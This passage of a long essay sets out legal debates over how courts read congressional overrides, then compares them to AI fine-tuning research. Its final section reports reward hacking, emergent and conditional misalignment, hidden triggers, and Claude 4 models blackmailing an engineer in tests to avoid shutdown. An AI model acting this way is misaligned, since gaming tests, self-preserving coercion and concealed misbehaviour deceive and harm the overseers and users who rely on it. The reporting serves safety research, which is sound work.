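Under her proposal, courts would presume that an override supersedes both the old decision's result and its interpretation of the statute's original words. The overridden interpretation would no longer bind lower courts. The Supreme Court could adopt both rules in an opinion, or Congress could enact them.

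Judges often treat Congress's silence about a situation as acceptance of the old reading. Widiss would have them treat it as disapproval unless something shows otherwise. She claims that Congress is far more likely than not to mean to reject the whole reading, though not that it always does.

In the park example, the judge deciding the horse-and-cart case would start by asking what "vehicle" means in an ordinance that counts a bicycle as one, rather than by applying the engine test. The obvious answer is a wheeled thing that carries people, which includes the cart. He could still conclude that vehicles need engines and that bicycles are an exception, but he would need a better reason than the council's failure to mention carts.

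The clearest reason to keep relying on part of an overridden decision would be a statute that writes that part into law while changing the rest, as Congress did with *Wards Cove* in 1991. A very narrow amendment, or one worded as an exception, would also count, as would the history of the question. If the old decision agreed with a long line of earlier rulings and Congress altered one detail, a judge could reasonably keep the remainder. If the decision broke with earlier rulings, or was the first on the point and Congress rejected it at once, the judge generally should not. Widiss allows old decisions more weight under statutes such as the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, whose few broad words Congress expects judges to develop case by case. A judge who consults committee reports may look for these reasons there too, but a judge who refuses to consult them can still apply the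 presumption using only the text.

The presumption does not affect constitutional rulings or parts of the old opinion unrelated to the override. Courts apply it alongside other rules of interpretation. If the park ordinance carries a criminal penalty and "vehicle" is still unclear after a fresh reading, the driver of the cart may go free under the rule of lenity.

Widiss considered a stricter rule, under which an override would always wipe out the old interpretation. This rule would be more predictable in some respects and harder to evade. But it would stretch narrow amendments beyond what a majority had approved, and judges could not limit the effect of a small change that an interest group had won for itself. She also doubted that the Supreme Court would adopt the rule, or obey it if it did.

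Widiss's two rules would change only some results. Courts would treat discrimination over breastfeeding as sex discrimination, because they would no longer rely on *Gilbert*. It would remain uncertain whether excluding contraception from a health plan is sex discrimination, because a judge could still describe the plan as denying the same benefit to both sexes. In *Ledbetter*, setting *Lorance* aside would have left the Court with two competing lines of decisions, and Widiss admits that the Court might still have ruled for Goodyear.

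She also admits that some judges would only pretend to read the statute afresh and would reach the result they had always intended. *Gross*, which the Court decided a few months after her article appeared, exposed a worse problem. The majority did read "because of" afresh, but it chose a meaning that Congress had rejected for Title VII. Her 2009 proposal allowed courts to follow Congress's new standard when interpreting related statutes, but did not require it. She has since added a second presumption, described in *Communication Breakdown*, that courts should interpret similar language in other statutes in line with the override if the words can reasonably be read that way. This deals with *Gross*, but it is much more ambitious than her first proposal because it applies Congress's choice to statutes that Congress did not amend.

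### The case for reading overrides narrowly

Both sides of this dispute say they are obeying Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2018) describes two main theories of how judges should obey Congress. Purposivists favour the interpretation that advances a statute's purpose, while textualists give priority to the meaning of its words. The choice between them matters most when Congress probably did not foresee the dispute, as is usual after a narrow override. Purposivists seldom need Widiss's presumption, because applying reasoning that Congress has denounced rarely advances Congress's purpose. Textualists have several reasons to resist the presumption.

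Textualists argue that only enacted text is law, and that a judge who asks what an amendment implies about words it left alone is enforcing something Congress never passed. But Congress never passed the old interpretation either. The park ordinance contains neither the engine test nor a rejection of it. Textualists can answer that precedent fills the gap. In *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment* (2015), the Supreme Court said its interpretations effectively become "part of the statutory scheme", which Congress can change like any other part. *Negative Legislation*, an essay published by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' organisation, quotes this passage to criticise it. On the Court's view, the engine test stands until an enactment removes it. This argument is good while the legislature has left a decision alone. But the Court gives its readings of statutes special protection because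 Congress can correct them, so once Congress has corrected one, the Court has much less reason to protect what remains of it.

An override may also stop where it does because its supporters lacked the votes to go further. Justice Scalia made a related point in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), describing Title VII as part of a package "containing many quids pro quo". A court that extends one side's gains may upset the bargain. Widiss accepts this risk, but replies that narrow words would still lead judges to narrow readings, and that legislators who want to keep the old interpretation can write it into the statute. Her reply is incomplete, because opponents of an override may be able to block broader words but unable to add an endorsement of the old decision. Still, blocking the broader words shows only that a majority would not enact the broad rule, not that a majority wanted the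 old one. When Congress has considered a broader provision and dropped it, as it did with time limits in 1991, courts should presume nothing either way and interpret the original words.

The textualists' best objection is that if Congress's silence can't prove approval of a decision, it can hardly prove disapproval. In the same opinion, Scalia listed the possible reasons why Congress had not responded to a decision: it might approve, be unable to agree on a change, not know about the decision, not care, or be guilty of "political cowardice". Widiss answers that an override is not silence, because Congress has looked at the decision and disliked at least one of its consequences. The amendment therefore cannot be better evidence of approval than inaction would have been. A judge in *Mojica v. Gannett Company, Inc*, a dispute about when the 1991 Act took effect, similarly wrote that overruling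 a case is not "tacit approval of the case's authority over future litigants".

This reply defeats the inference that Congress approved the old reasoning for everything it did not mention, but it doesn't establish that Congress disapproved. To establish that, Widiss needs her claim about what legislators usually intend, which she based on civil rights cases that she acknowledged might be unrepresentative. Christiansen and Eskridge found that the large majority of overrides update the law rather than correct the Court. Updating overrides often come years or decades after the decision, and in two cases centuries. The old interpretation may well have been sound in such cases, so judges should apply the presumption weakly, if at all, to updating overrides. It is better suited to restorative ones. Widiss's list of factors that can rebut the presumption allows for this distinction, though a judge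 who won't read committee reports may have trouble telling which kind of override is involved.

Her second rule, which frees lower courts from the overridden interpretation, raises a separate problem. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), the Supreme Court told appeals courts to follow a decision that directly controls a case, even if the Court's other decisions have undermined the reasons for it, and to leave to the Supreme Court "the prerogative of overruling its own decisions". If every trial judge could decide which precedents Congress had discredited, courts in neighbouring districts might read the same statute differently for years. A cautious judge would apply the old decision and say in the opinion that the Supreme Court should reconsider it.

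Widiss discusses this alternative and rejects it. Many questions never reach the Supreme Court, and lower courts could get others wrong for years while they waited. If a trial judge discards too much of a precedent, the losing side can appeal. *Rodriguez de Quijas* also concerned a conflict between the Court's own decisions, which only the Court can resolve, whereas a lower court applying an amended statute has to decide what the amendment did. These are good arguments when the old decision applied to the new situation only by analogy, as *Gilbert* did to breastfeeding. They are weaker when the Supreme Court had already decided the same question and Congress then amended a related provision, and in that case waiting for the Court seems right.

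One of her arguments for the second rule is less persuasive. Trial judges kept applying *Gilbert* after the Supreme Court said in 1983 that Congress had rejected its reasoning, and she concludes from this that lower courts need an assurance that they may disregard overridden precedents. But the Supreme Court had already given those judges that assurance about *Gilbert*, so a general rule probably would not have persuaded them.

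Textualists could also accept Widiss's complaint about inconsistency but conclude that courts should always read overrides narrowly, so that Congress would know exactly what it had to write. Widiss agrees that any settled rule would be more predictable than current practice. But she objects that this one would still treat similar workers differently, and that overrides would be harder to pass if they had to cover everything. Congress can in principle correct a narrow reading with another override, as it did after *Ledbetter*. But Christiansen and Eskridge found that overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell steeply after 1998, so Congress may not pass a second override if it drafts the first too narrowly.

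### Brudney's objection from the other side

The legal scholar James Brudney argued in a 2012 reply to Widiss that her approach relies too much on trust in judges. Judges are supposed to act as Congress's faithful agents, and in his view an override shows that Congress no longer trusts the Court to do so on that subject. He therefore sees little sense in returning the question to the same judges with another presumption to apply. He points out that courts often reached the rejected decisions by relying on ordinary meaning and canons of interpretation. After an override, he would have judges give those tools less weight and look at how Congress explained its disapproval in a statement of purpose or, more often, in committee and conference reports.

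Those reports often contain the best evidence, but they can outlast the provisions they explain. *Underwrites, Overrides, and Recovered Precedents*, a comment by a former Senate lawyer who strongly defends the use of legislative history, gives an example. Committees in both houses endorse a court decision about one part of the bankruptcy code. The bill's supporters then take that part out of the bill to get the 60 votes they need in the Senate. The endorsement remains in the reports, but no text in the enacted statute relates to the decision, so a court should give the endorsement little weight.

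Brudney's remedy also would not affect judges who refuse to read the reports. Widiss designed her presumption so that those judges could apply it too. A judge can combine the two proposals by starting with the presumption and then using the reports to decide whether anything rebuts it, where the reports concern words that Congress enacted.

Later work examines decisions that legislatures approve of. Leib and Brudney, in *Legislative Underwrites*, call such approval an underwrite. An override can also be an underwrite. If the Supreme Court replaces one reading of a statute with another and Congress then rejects the new reading, Congress may have endorsed the old one. *Underwrites, Overrides, and Recovered Precedents* calls the decision that adopted the old reading a recovered precedent, and takes its main example from the override of *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union*.

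### Patterson and the return of earlier law

In 1989, *Patterson* held that section 1981 did not cover harassment on the job. Congress overrode it by defining "make and enforce contracts" to include performing and ending a contract and enjoying all its benefits. The definition did not mention retaliation.

In *CBOCS West, Inc. v. Humphries* (2008), the Supreme Court returned to the law before *Patterson* and allowed a retaliation claim under section 1981. Hedrick Humphries, a Black assistant manager at a Cracker Barrel restaurant, said the company had dismissed him partly because he complained that another assistant manager had dismissed a Black employee because of her race. He lost his Title VII claims for not paying the filing fees on time, so he had to rely on section 1981. The earlier law included *Sullivan v. Little Hunting Park* (1969). Sullivan, who was white, had rented his house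 to a Black tenant and assigned him a share in the corporation that ran a private park. The corporation rejected the tenant because of his race and expelled Sullivan when he protested. The Court let Sullivan sue under a companion statute on property rights, and appeals courts then allowed retaliation claims under section 1981 as well.

Widiss's rules would have removed one argument against Humphries. Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook dissented when the case was before the Seventh Circuit appeals court, in *Humphries v. CBOCS West, Inc* (2007). According to Widiss, he reasoned that legislation does not overrule Supreme Court decisions, so judges still had to follow the part of *Patterson* that required them to minimise the overlap between section 1981 and Title VII. His argument openly relied on a shadow precedent, and it was weak because Congress had deliberately made the two statutes overlap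 across most of employment in its 1991 amendment.

But a judge could follow both of Widiss's rules and still agree with Justice Thomas's dissent, which Scalia joined. Thomas did not need *Patterson*, because he read section 1981 for himself as a ban on racial discrimination. He reasoned that an employer who punishes a complaint is reacting to what the worker did, not to his race. He called the majority's reliance on precedent "ersatz", since the Court had never decided whether section 1981 covers retaliation. Humphries won because the majority set *Patterson* aside and gave new force to the decisions that *Patterson* had interrupted.

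The majority had good grounds for doing so. After 1991, appeals courts had gone back to allowing retaliation claims, and the House report on the amendment listed retaliation among the claims it would protect. Courts have no earlier law to restore when the overridden decision was the first on its question.

A restored decision can be as hard to apply as an override. The 1991 Act endorsed *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), which had applied section 1981 to private schools, by stating that the section protects its rights against "nongovernmental discrimination". *Underwrites, Overrides, and Recovered Precedents* reports that appeals courts have still split over whether private parties can violate another clause of the section, which guarantees the equal benefit of all laws. One side can argue, much as courts do when they read overrides narrowly, that Congress endorsed *Runyon* only for contracts because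 *Runyon* was about contracts.

### Barker and judge-made law

A British example shows a limit of Widiss's approach. Mesothelioma is a cancer that asbestos can cause decades after exposure. When someone has worked with asbestos for several employers, doctors cannot tell which one was responsible. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let victims sue any employer that had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it held that each employer owed only a share of the damages proportional to the risk it had created. Many of the employers no longer existed, so victims and their families stood to lose a large part of their compensation. Within three months Parliament passed the Compensation Act 2006, which makes each responsible employer liable for the whole loss, but only in mesothelioma cases.

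Courts kept applying *Barker* wherever the Act did not apply. *International Energy Group v Zurich* (2015) came from Guernsey, which is outside the Act's reach. An employer there had exposed a worker to asbestos for 27 years, and Zurich was responsible for six years of its insurance. The UK Supreme Court held that *Barker* was still the common law in Guernsey and that Zurich owed only a proportionate share of the worker's damages. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal applied *Barker* to a man's death from lung cancer. The defendants accounted for 35.2 per cent of his exposure to asbestos and had to pay only that share of the damages. If he had died of mesothelioma, his family could have recovered full damages from any one of them under the Act.

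This looks like a shadow precedent, and it produces the unfairness Widiss complains of, since families with much the same problem of proof receive very different sums. But most of her argument does not apply. *Barker* was a decision about the common law, so there was no earlier statute whose interpretation Parliament could correct. Judges had made the rule about shares, and they remained responsible for it wherever Parliament had not legislated. The Act is also limited to one named disease. Widiss makes an allowance for statutes that judges develop like common law, which suggests that courts may keep an old decision more readily in such a case.

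A court that keeps an overridden decision should still do so only because it thinks the decision is right. Parliament's quick reversal is a reason for the UK Supreme Court to reconsider *Barker*, though perhaps not a strong one. Full liability falls on whichever employer or insurer still exists. Parliament may have accepted that for mesothelioma, which is nearly always caused by asbestos, but not wanted it for lung cancer, which has other common causes such as smoking.

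### What legislatures can do

Drafters could easily prevent some of these disputes by naming the decision they are overriding. *Identifying Congressional Overrides Should Not Be This Hard* (Widiss, 2014) suggests that Congress refer to the affected precedents in statutory language. When Congress names a decision at all, it usually does so in a statement of findings or purpose. According to the Federalist Society essay, the office that compiles the United States Code often leaves these statements out, so a lawyer who looks up the amended section may never see them. Naming a decision mainly helps lawyers who do not know about the override. It did not stop courts from applying the two decisions named in the ADA Amendments Act.

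Congress can also use the operative text to reject a court's reasoning. Widiss advises it to respond to the court's main reason rather than just the facts of the case, to draft the change as a definition of the existing words, and to make clear that any examples are only illustrations. The council could have written that "vehicle" includes anything that carries people, with or without an engine, such as a bicycle. Congress should also avoid saying that it is "expanding" the law when it means to correct a court.

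*Negative Legislation* proposes a statute that would declare a named interpretation incorrect without replacing it. This would let legislators act when they agree that a decision is wrong but cannot agree on what the rule should be. Suppose a sentencing law is unclear about whether judges may consider a prisoner's rehabilitation, later changes in the law, both, or neither, and a court decides that they may consider only rehabilitation. Forty per cent of Congress agrees with the court. The other 60 per cent is split between allowing both and allowing neither, so it could not pass a new rule, but it could declare the court's interpretation incorrect.

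The Federalist Society essay addresses the constitutional objection that Congress would be telling judges how to decide cases if it ruled out one possible meaning of a statute. Congress may not dictate the result of a particular case under existing law, but it may change the law, even while cases are pending, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992). Ruling out a meaning changes the law, so the essay is probably right that Congress may do it.

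It might not work very well, though. The essay concedes that the next court may choose something worse, as happened to older workers in *Gross*. If the council had only rejected the engine test, the next judge might have held that a vehicle must have four wheels, and the cyclist would have gone free again.

Amending related statutes together would avoid the inference that the Court drew in *Gross*, but it is hard to cover them all. Courts use Title VII as a guide to housing and education statutes as well as employment ones, and each statute that drafters add gives opponents more to dispute.

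A more general solution would be for Congress to legislate on precedent itself. John Harrison argued in *The Power of Congress over the Rules of Precedent* (2000) that Congress has this power because the Constitution does not fix the rules by which courts follow earlier decisions. If he is right, Congress could enact Widiss's two rules once, for every future override. Widiss cites Nicholas Rosenkranz, who thinks Congress may adopt rules for interpreting statutes, but also Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash, who question whether it can dictate how courts interpret later statutes.

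Harrison's argument is easiest to accept for the rule about lower courts. A statute saying that an overridden interpretation no longer binds them would lift an obligation that courts created, without telling any judge what to decide. The presumption is harder to defend as legislation, because a Congress that enacted it would be telling courts what later Congresses meant by their silence. A later Congress could repeal the presumption, but members voting on an override might not know it existed.

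Widiss also suggested in 2009 that Congress could ask an agency to work out how far an override extends. At the time, courts generally had to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so an agency would now usually have to persuade the judge that its interpretation of an override is right.

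None of these methods can cover every later case. Courts often give several reasons for a decision, and when Congress settles a disagreement among appeals courts, there may be many more reasons to address. If Congress rejects the main reason and ignores a secondary one, a court may infer that Congress accepted the secondary one, but answering them all makes the statute long and confusing. Future disputes will also involve facts that no one has yet taken to court. A council that bans bicycles, scooters and skateboards from a park leaves out the horse and cart. If it instead bans everything on wheels, it also bans prams and wheelchairs, and will probably have to amend the ordinance again to exempt them. A prosecutor could then argue that children's tricycles are still banned, because the council would have exempted them too if it had wanted them in the park.

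## AI models whose corrections do not reach neighbouring situations

Developers who correct an AI model face a version of the council's problem, because the model will be used in situations that nobody tested. They mostly correct it with examples of good behaviour rather than a written rule. Experiments since 2023 have found that some of these corrections fail as soon as the model has tools to use, while others spread to subjects the examples never mentioned.

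### What fine-tuning changes

A language model produces text by calculating with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model predicts a vast body of text well, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning then adjusts them further to change how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with a good response to each, and the algorithm makes those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

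Neither method stores a rule for the model to look up later. The parameters that fine-tuning adjusts also produce the model's answers to every other prompt. Training on one kind of question may therefore change the answers to a different kind, or leave the answers to a closely related kind unchanged. Researchers call a model's behaviour outside its training examples generalization, and usually have to test for it.

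*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) distinguishes training, which reduces a model's errors on a finite set of examples, from learning, which reduces its expected error across all the situations the examples came from. Training often leads to learning, but a model can also fit its examples while getting worse on other cases.

The definition of learning assumes that the examples come from the situations in which the model will be used. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on chat prompts, tests it on 10,000 more, and finds no bad behaviour. If a tenth of the model's real tasks involve tools, and it behaves badly in 30 per cent of those, its true failure rate is about 3 per cent, which testing on more chat prompts would not reveal.

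*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses learning theory to study the problem. It treats each requirement on a model as a proxy for what developers really want, and asks how many proxies a learner must observe to do well on the rest. The answer depends on how one assumes the observed and unobserved requirements are connected. In practice, developers don't know how they are connected, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

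### Edited facts

The simplest correction to study is a change to a single fact. Knowledge editing methods alter a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to one question, ideally without disturbing anything else. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked whether the facts that follow from the new one change too. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's team from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also change his league and country of residence.

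One of their examples gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. It should also include Carminowe when asked for the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister and give the same answer as before about who his mother is.

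Cohen and colleagues built thousands of such edits and tested three editing methods on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that had worked, and only follow-up questions whose original answers the model had known. Average accuracy on the follow-up questions was between 38 and 66 per cent. The models did well when a question used another name for the same person. They did much worse on questions about logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. With one method, GPT-J got 53.8 per cent of these questions right for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5 per cent for facts about popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them.

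Most of the failures were new errors or evasions such as "unknown". In a sample of wrong answers after edits by the same method, only 20 to 27 per cent, depending on the model, repeated the original answer. Editing is therefore an imperfect parallel to shadow precedents, where the old reasoning survives intact.

The researchers got better results by leaving the parameters unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This simpler technique beat the same editing method by more than 10 percentage points on one model and by 29 on another. The models could often work out the consequences of a fact stated in the prompt, but editing the fact in their parameters did not reliably change their answers about its consequences.

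These scores are now dated. The smallest of the main models had 1.5 billion parameters, and Cohen and colleagues found that larger models handled ripple effects better. But researchers are still studying the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) addresses it and cites another 2026 paper on predicting which ripple effects an edit will have.

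### Well behaved in chat, misaligned with tools

Developers who correct a model's behaviour rather than its facts rarely have a list of what else should change as a result. The clearest case of a correction that did not reach neighbouring situations comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets a high score without doing the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which a program could exit before any of the tests had run, or recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs.

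The cheating models also showed misalignment, or harmful behaviour their developers did not want, in tests that had nothing to do with programming. Anthropic then gave them ordinary safety training, using prompts that looked like chat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests but persisted in agentic ones, where a model takes actions to carry out a task rather than just answering. On some agentic tests, up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained.

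That figure is the share of the earlier misbehaviour rate that remained after the safety training. A model that misbehaved in 20 of 100 agentic trials before the training would still misbehave in up to 14 of 100 afterwards. This was the worst result among several tests, but a developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the fault was gone.

Anthropic found a similar gap in models it had released. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*: the safety training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or the safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data had been chat without tools, which had been enough when people used the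 models mostly for chat.

Part of their evidence is that the models became better behaved during further training, which would be odd if that training were causing the problem. They also changed the safety exercises slightly, leaving the users' harmful requests as they were but adding descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the request, and more varied background instructions. Misalignment in the agentic scenarios still fell somewhat faster, so part of the problem may have been that the earlier exercises did not look like agentic tasks.

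*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of tools more directly. A model that always refused certain prompts in plain chat committed many more violations on the same prompts once it could run tools. In some cases it wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway. Training that rewards a model for writing refusals may therefore leave its actions unchanged.

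How often cheating on code leads to wider misalignment is less certain. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the first half of Anthropic's experiment on openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of the models learned to cheat, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. In the runs where models had learned about the cheats from training documents alone, average misalignment over six tests ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent. The highest average came almost entirely from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so 65 per cent of the time. Golechha and colleagues did not test whether chat-based safety training repairs the misalignment, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's 70 per cent.

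Anthropic had success with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt states that the bad behaviour is allowed, for example that the model may exploit the tests. The idea is that the model still learns to cheat, but the training no longer connects cheating with being malicious in general. Dubiński and colleagues report that this cut the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

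How developers convey the permission seems to matter. When Anthropic rewrote finished episodes to say that cheating was acceptable and then fine-tuned a model on them, the model remained misaligned, especially in agentic tests. *Shallow Beliefs* also reports that models trained on about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour still became misaligned when they later learned to cheat.

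### Narrow training that spreads widely

In other experiments, training on one narrow subject changes behaviour well beyond that subject. In the best-known case, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

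In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on wrong advice, like training on bad code, can make a model broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset had this effect. After training on bad car advice, a model that was asked for quick ways to make money suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

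To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. This tool breaks the activity down into many features, some of which people can interpret. One feature had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

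This offers an explanation for the spread. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Strengthening its imitation of villains is an efficient way to fit bad answers about cars, but this also strengthens the villains' other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening individual features raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent. The paper traced these features back to web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

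The effects of good training also spread to other subjects. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct code. After about 120 examples, misalignment on their questions had fallen to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps.

A few dozen steps of training on health advice also changed the model's answers about money, politics and power, which is good evidence that corrections can spread beyond the subject developers train on. This spread makes sense if the fault and the correction both act on a few shared features, but it would be hard to explain if the model had learned each bad answer separately.

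But the experiment was a fairly easy case, because the fault came from a short, recent round of fine-tuning on one dataset and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to normal within 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with correct code. The researchers suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of the fault rather than reversing the original training. They also say their results do not show that light fine-tuning can mitigate every kind of misalignment.

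The effects of bad training also spread unevenly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on ordinary questions, but 65 per cent when the prompt resembled a programming task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict which questions it will later answer badly. So the result depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining, not only on the narrow training examples.

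### Repairs that pass the usual tests

If misalignment is worst when prompts resemble the bad training data, a repair might remove it from answers to ordinary questions but not from answers to prompts like those. Dubiński and colleagues tested this for several remedies, including the one that had worked for OpenAI. They asked each model the usual questions, such as how to make a quick buck, first alone and then with a reminder of the bad training. For models trained on insecure code, the reminder was an instruction to fill in the answer as a piece of Python text. Models without the bad training showed little or no misalignment when given the same reminders.

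| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder of the bad training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with good chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes mixed with safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
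| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the recipe experiment, the training data contained a poisonous ingredient only when the dish was fish. Afterwards the model answered ordinary questions normally, but it gave a misaligned answer 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment was as broad as before and not limited to recipes, but now appeared mainly in certain contexts. They call this conditional misalignment.

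Mixing good data with bad did worst in these tests. With 90 per cent insecure code, the model still did almost perfectly on the ordinary questions, but a quarter of its answers in the Python format were misaligned. Training on good examples afterwards was much more effective. It left 0.41 per cent of answers misaligned with the reminder, which is very small, though about ten times the rate without it. This partly supports Wang and colleagues, since the later training also removed nearly all of the hidden misalignment. It contrasts with the 70 per cent that remained on some agentic tests at Anthropic, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters.

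Dubiński and colleagues found similar problems with inoculation prompting. One of their datasets contained 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models trained on it gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the instruction was absent, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers put the instruction back, those seven gave the name nearly every time. Some also did so after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

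A different inoculation instruction produced a much narrower trigger, so this is more a warning than a prediction. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, while Anthropic used reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering. Misalignment under the training instruction fell with two changes that brought the experiments closer to Anthropic's method. It was 11.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 learned from its own responses, compared with 21.6 per cent when it learned from another model's. In another model, it fell from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent after a change that included adding written reasoning to the training data. Anthropic's figure of 75 to 90 per cent may therefore be a fair measure of its own remedy. But Anthropic measured it without the inoculation instruction in the test prompts, so it does not show what the models would do if a similar instruction appeared in use.

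### Do models return to their earlier training?

A correction could also reach a neighbouring situation and later wear off. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that corrections to language models generally tend to wear off, and calls this tendency elasticity.

The argument uses compression to measure how well a model fits a body of text, because better predictions let a program store the text in a smaller file. The paper argues that when further training disturbs a model, the model's fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Alignment data is far smaller than pretraining data, so the model loses much more of what it learned from the alignment data and moves back towards its pretraining. The researchers found that the effect grew with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. They had not tested it systematically over the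 whole course of pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

Kutasov and colleagues also write of models "reverting" to pretraining, but in a different sense. In their account, the safety training never covered the blackmail scenario, so Claude continued it as it would a dramatic story about an AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. The training had mostly corrected the behaviour of a character called Claude in chats, so the misbehaviour there did not come from a correction wearing off.

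Later studies give mixed results on whether corrections wear off. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents given extra safety training kept 84 per cent of the resulting gain after further training to be more helpful. The researchers had expected a dramatic loss of safety, based on earlier work on chat models. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and say that these persisted under adversarial pressure.

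Both results suggest that models don't always return to their earlier behaviour. But the later training in such studies often doesn't reward the behaviour that the correction was meant to stop. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, cite one study in which a small fraction of conflicting data erased the effects of earlier alignment training, and another in which some effects disappeared during ordinary training for ability.

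To test the harder case themselves, they trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through this second stage, the model trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for the original model after the same rewards. By the end the two were about equal. Training on the constitution had slowed the change, but a constitution without the rule against harm slowed it about as much, so that rule was probably not responsible.

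A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the models with the constitution learned to cheat there as well. But they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the programming ones, so the bad training also did not fully carry over.

### Reasons against examples

Anthropic has compared training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like those in which Claude had misbehaved, and kept only responses in which the model did not take the unethical option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered its average misalignment over three tests from 22 to 15 per cent, a small gain given how closely the training examples resembled the tests.

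They then generated new responses under an instruction to think carefully about ethics and about an AI's role, and deleted the instruction before training. In these responses, the model again did not take the unethical option, but it explained why more often. Training on the best version lowered misalignment to about 3 per cent.

The next dataset resembled the test less. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice, so the model neither faces the dilemma nor acts. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on roughly 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also behaved better in a broader assessment.

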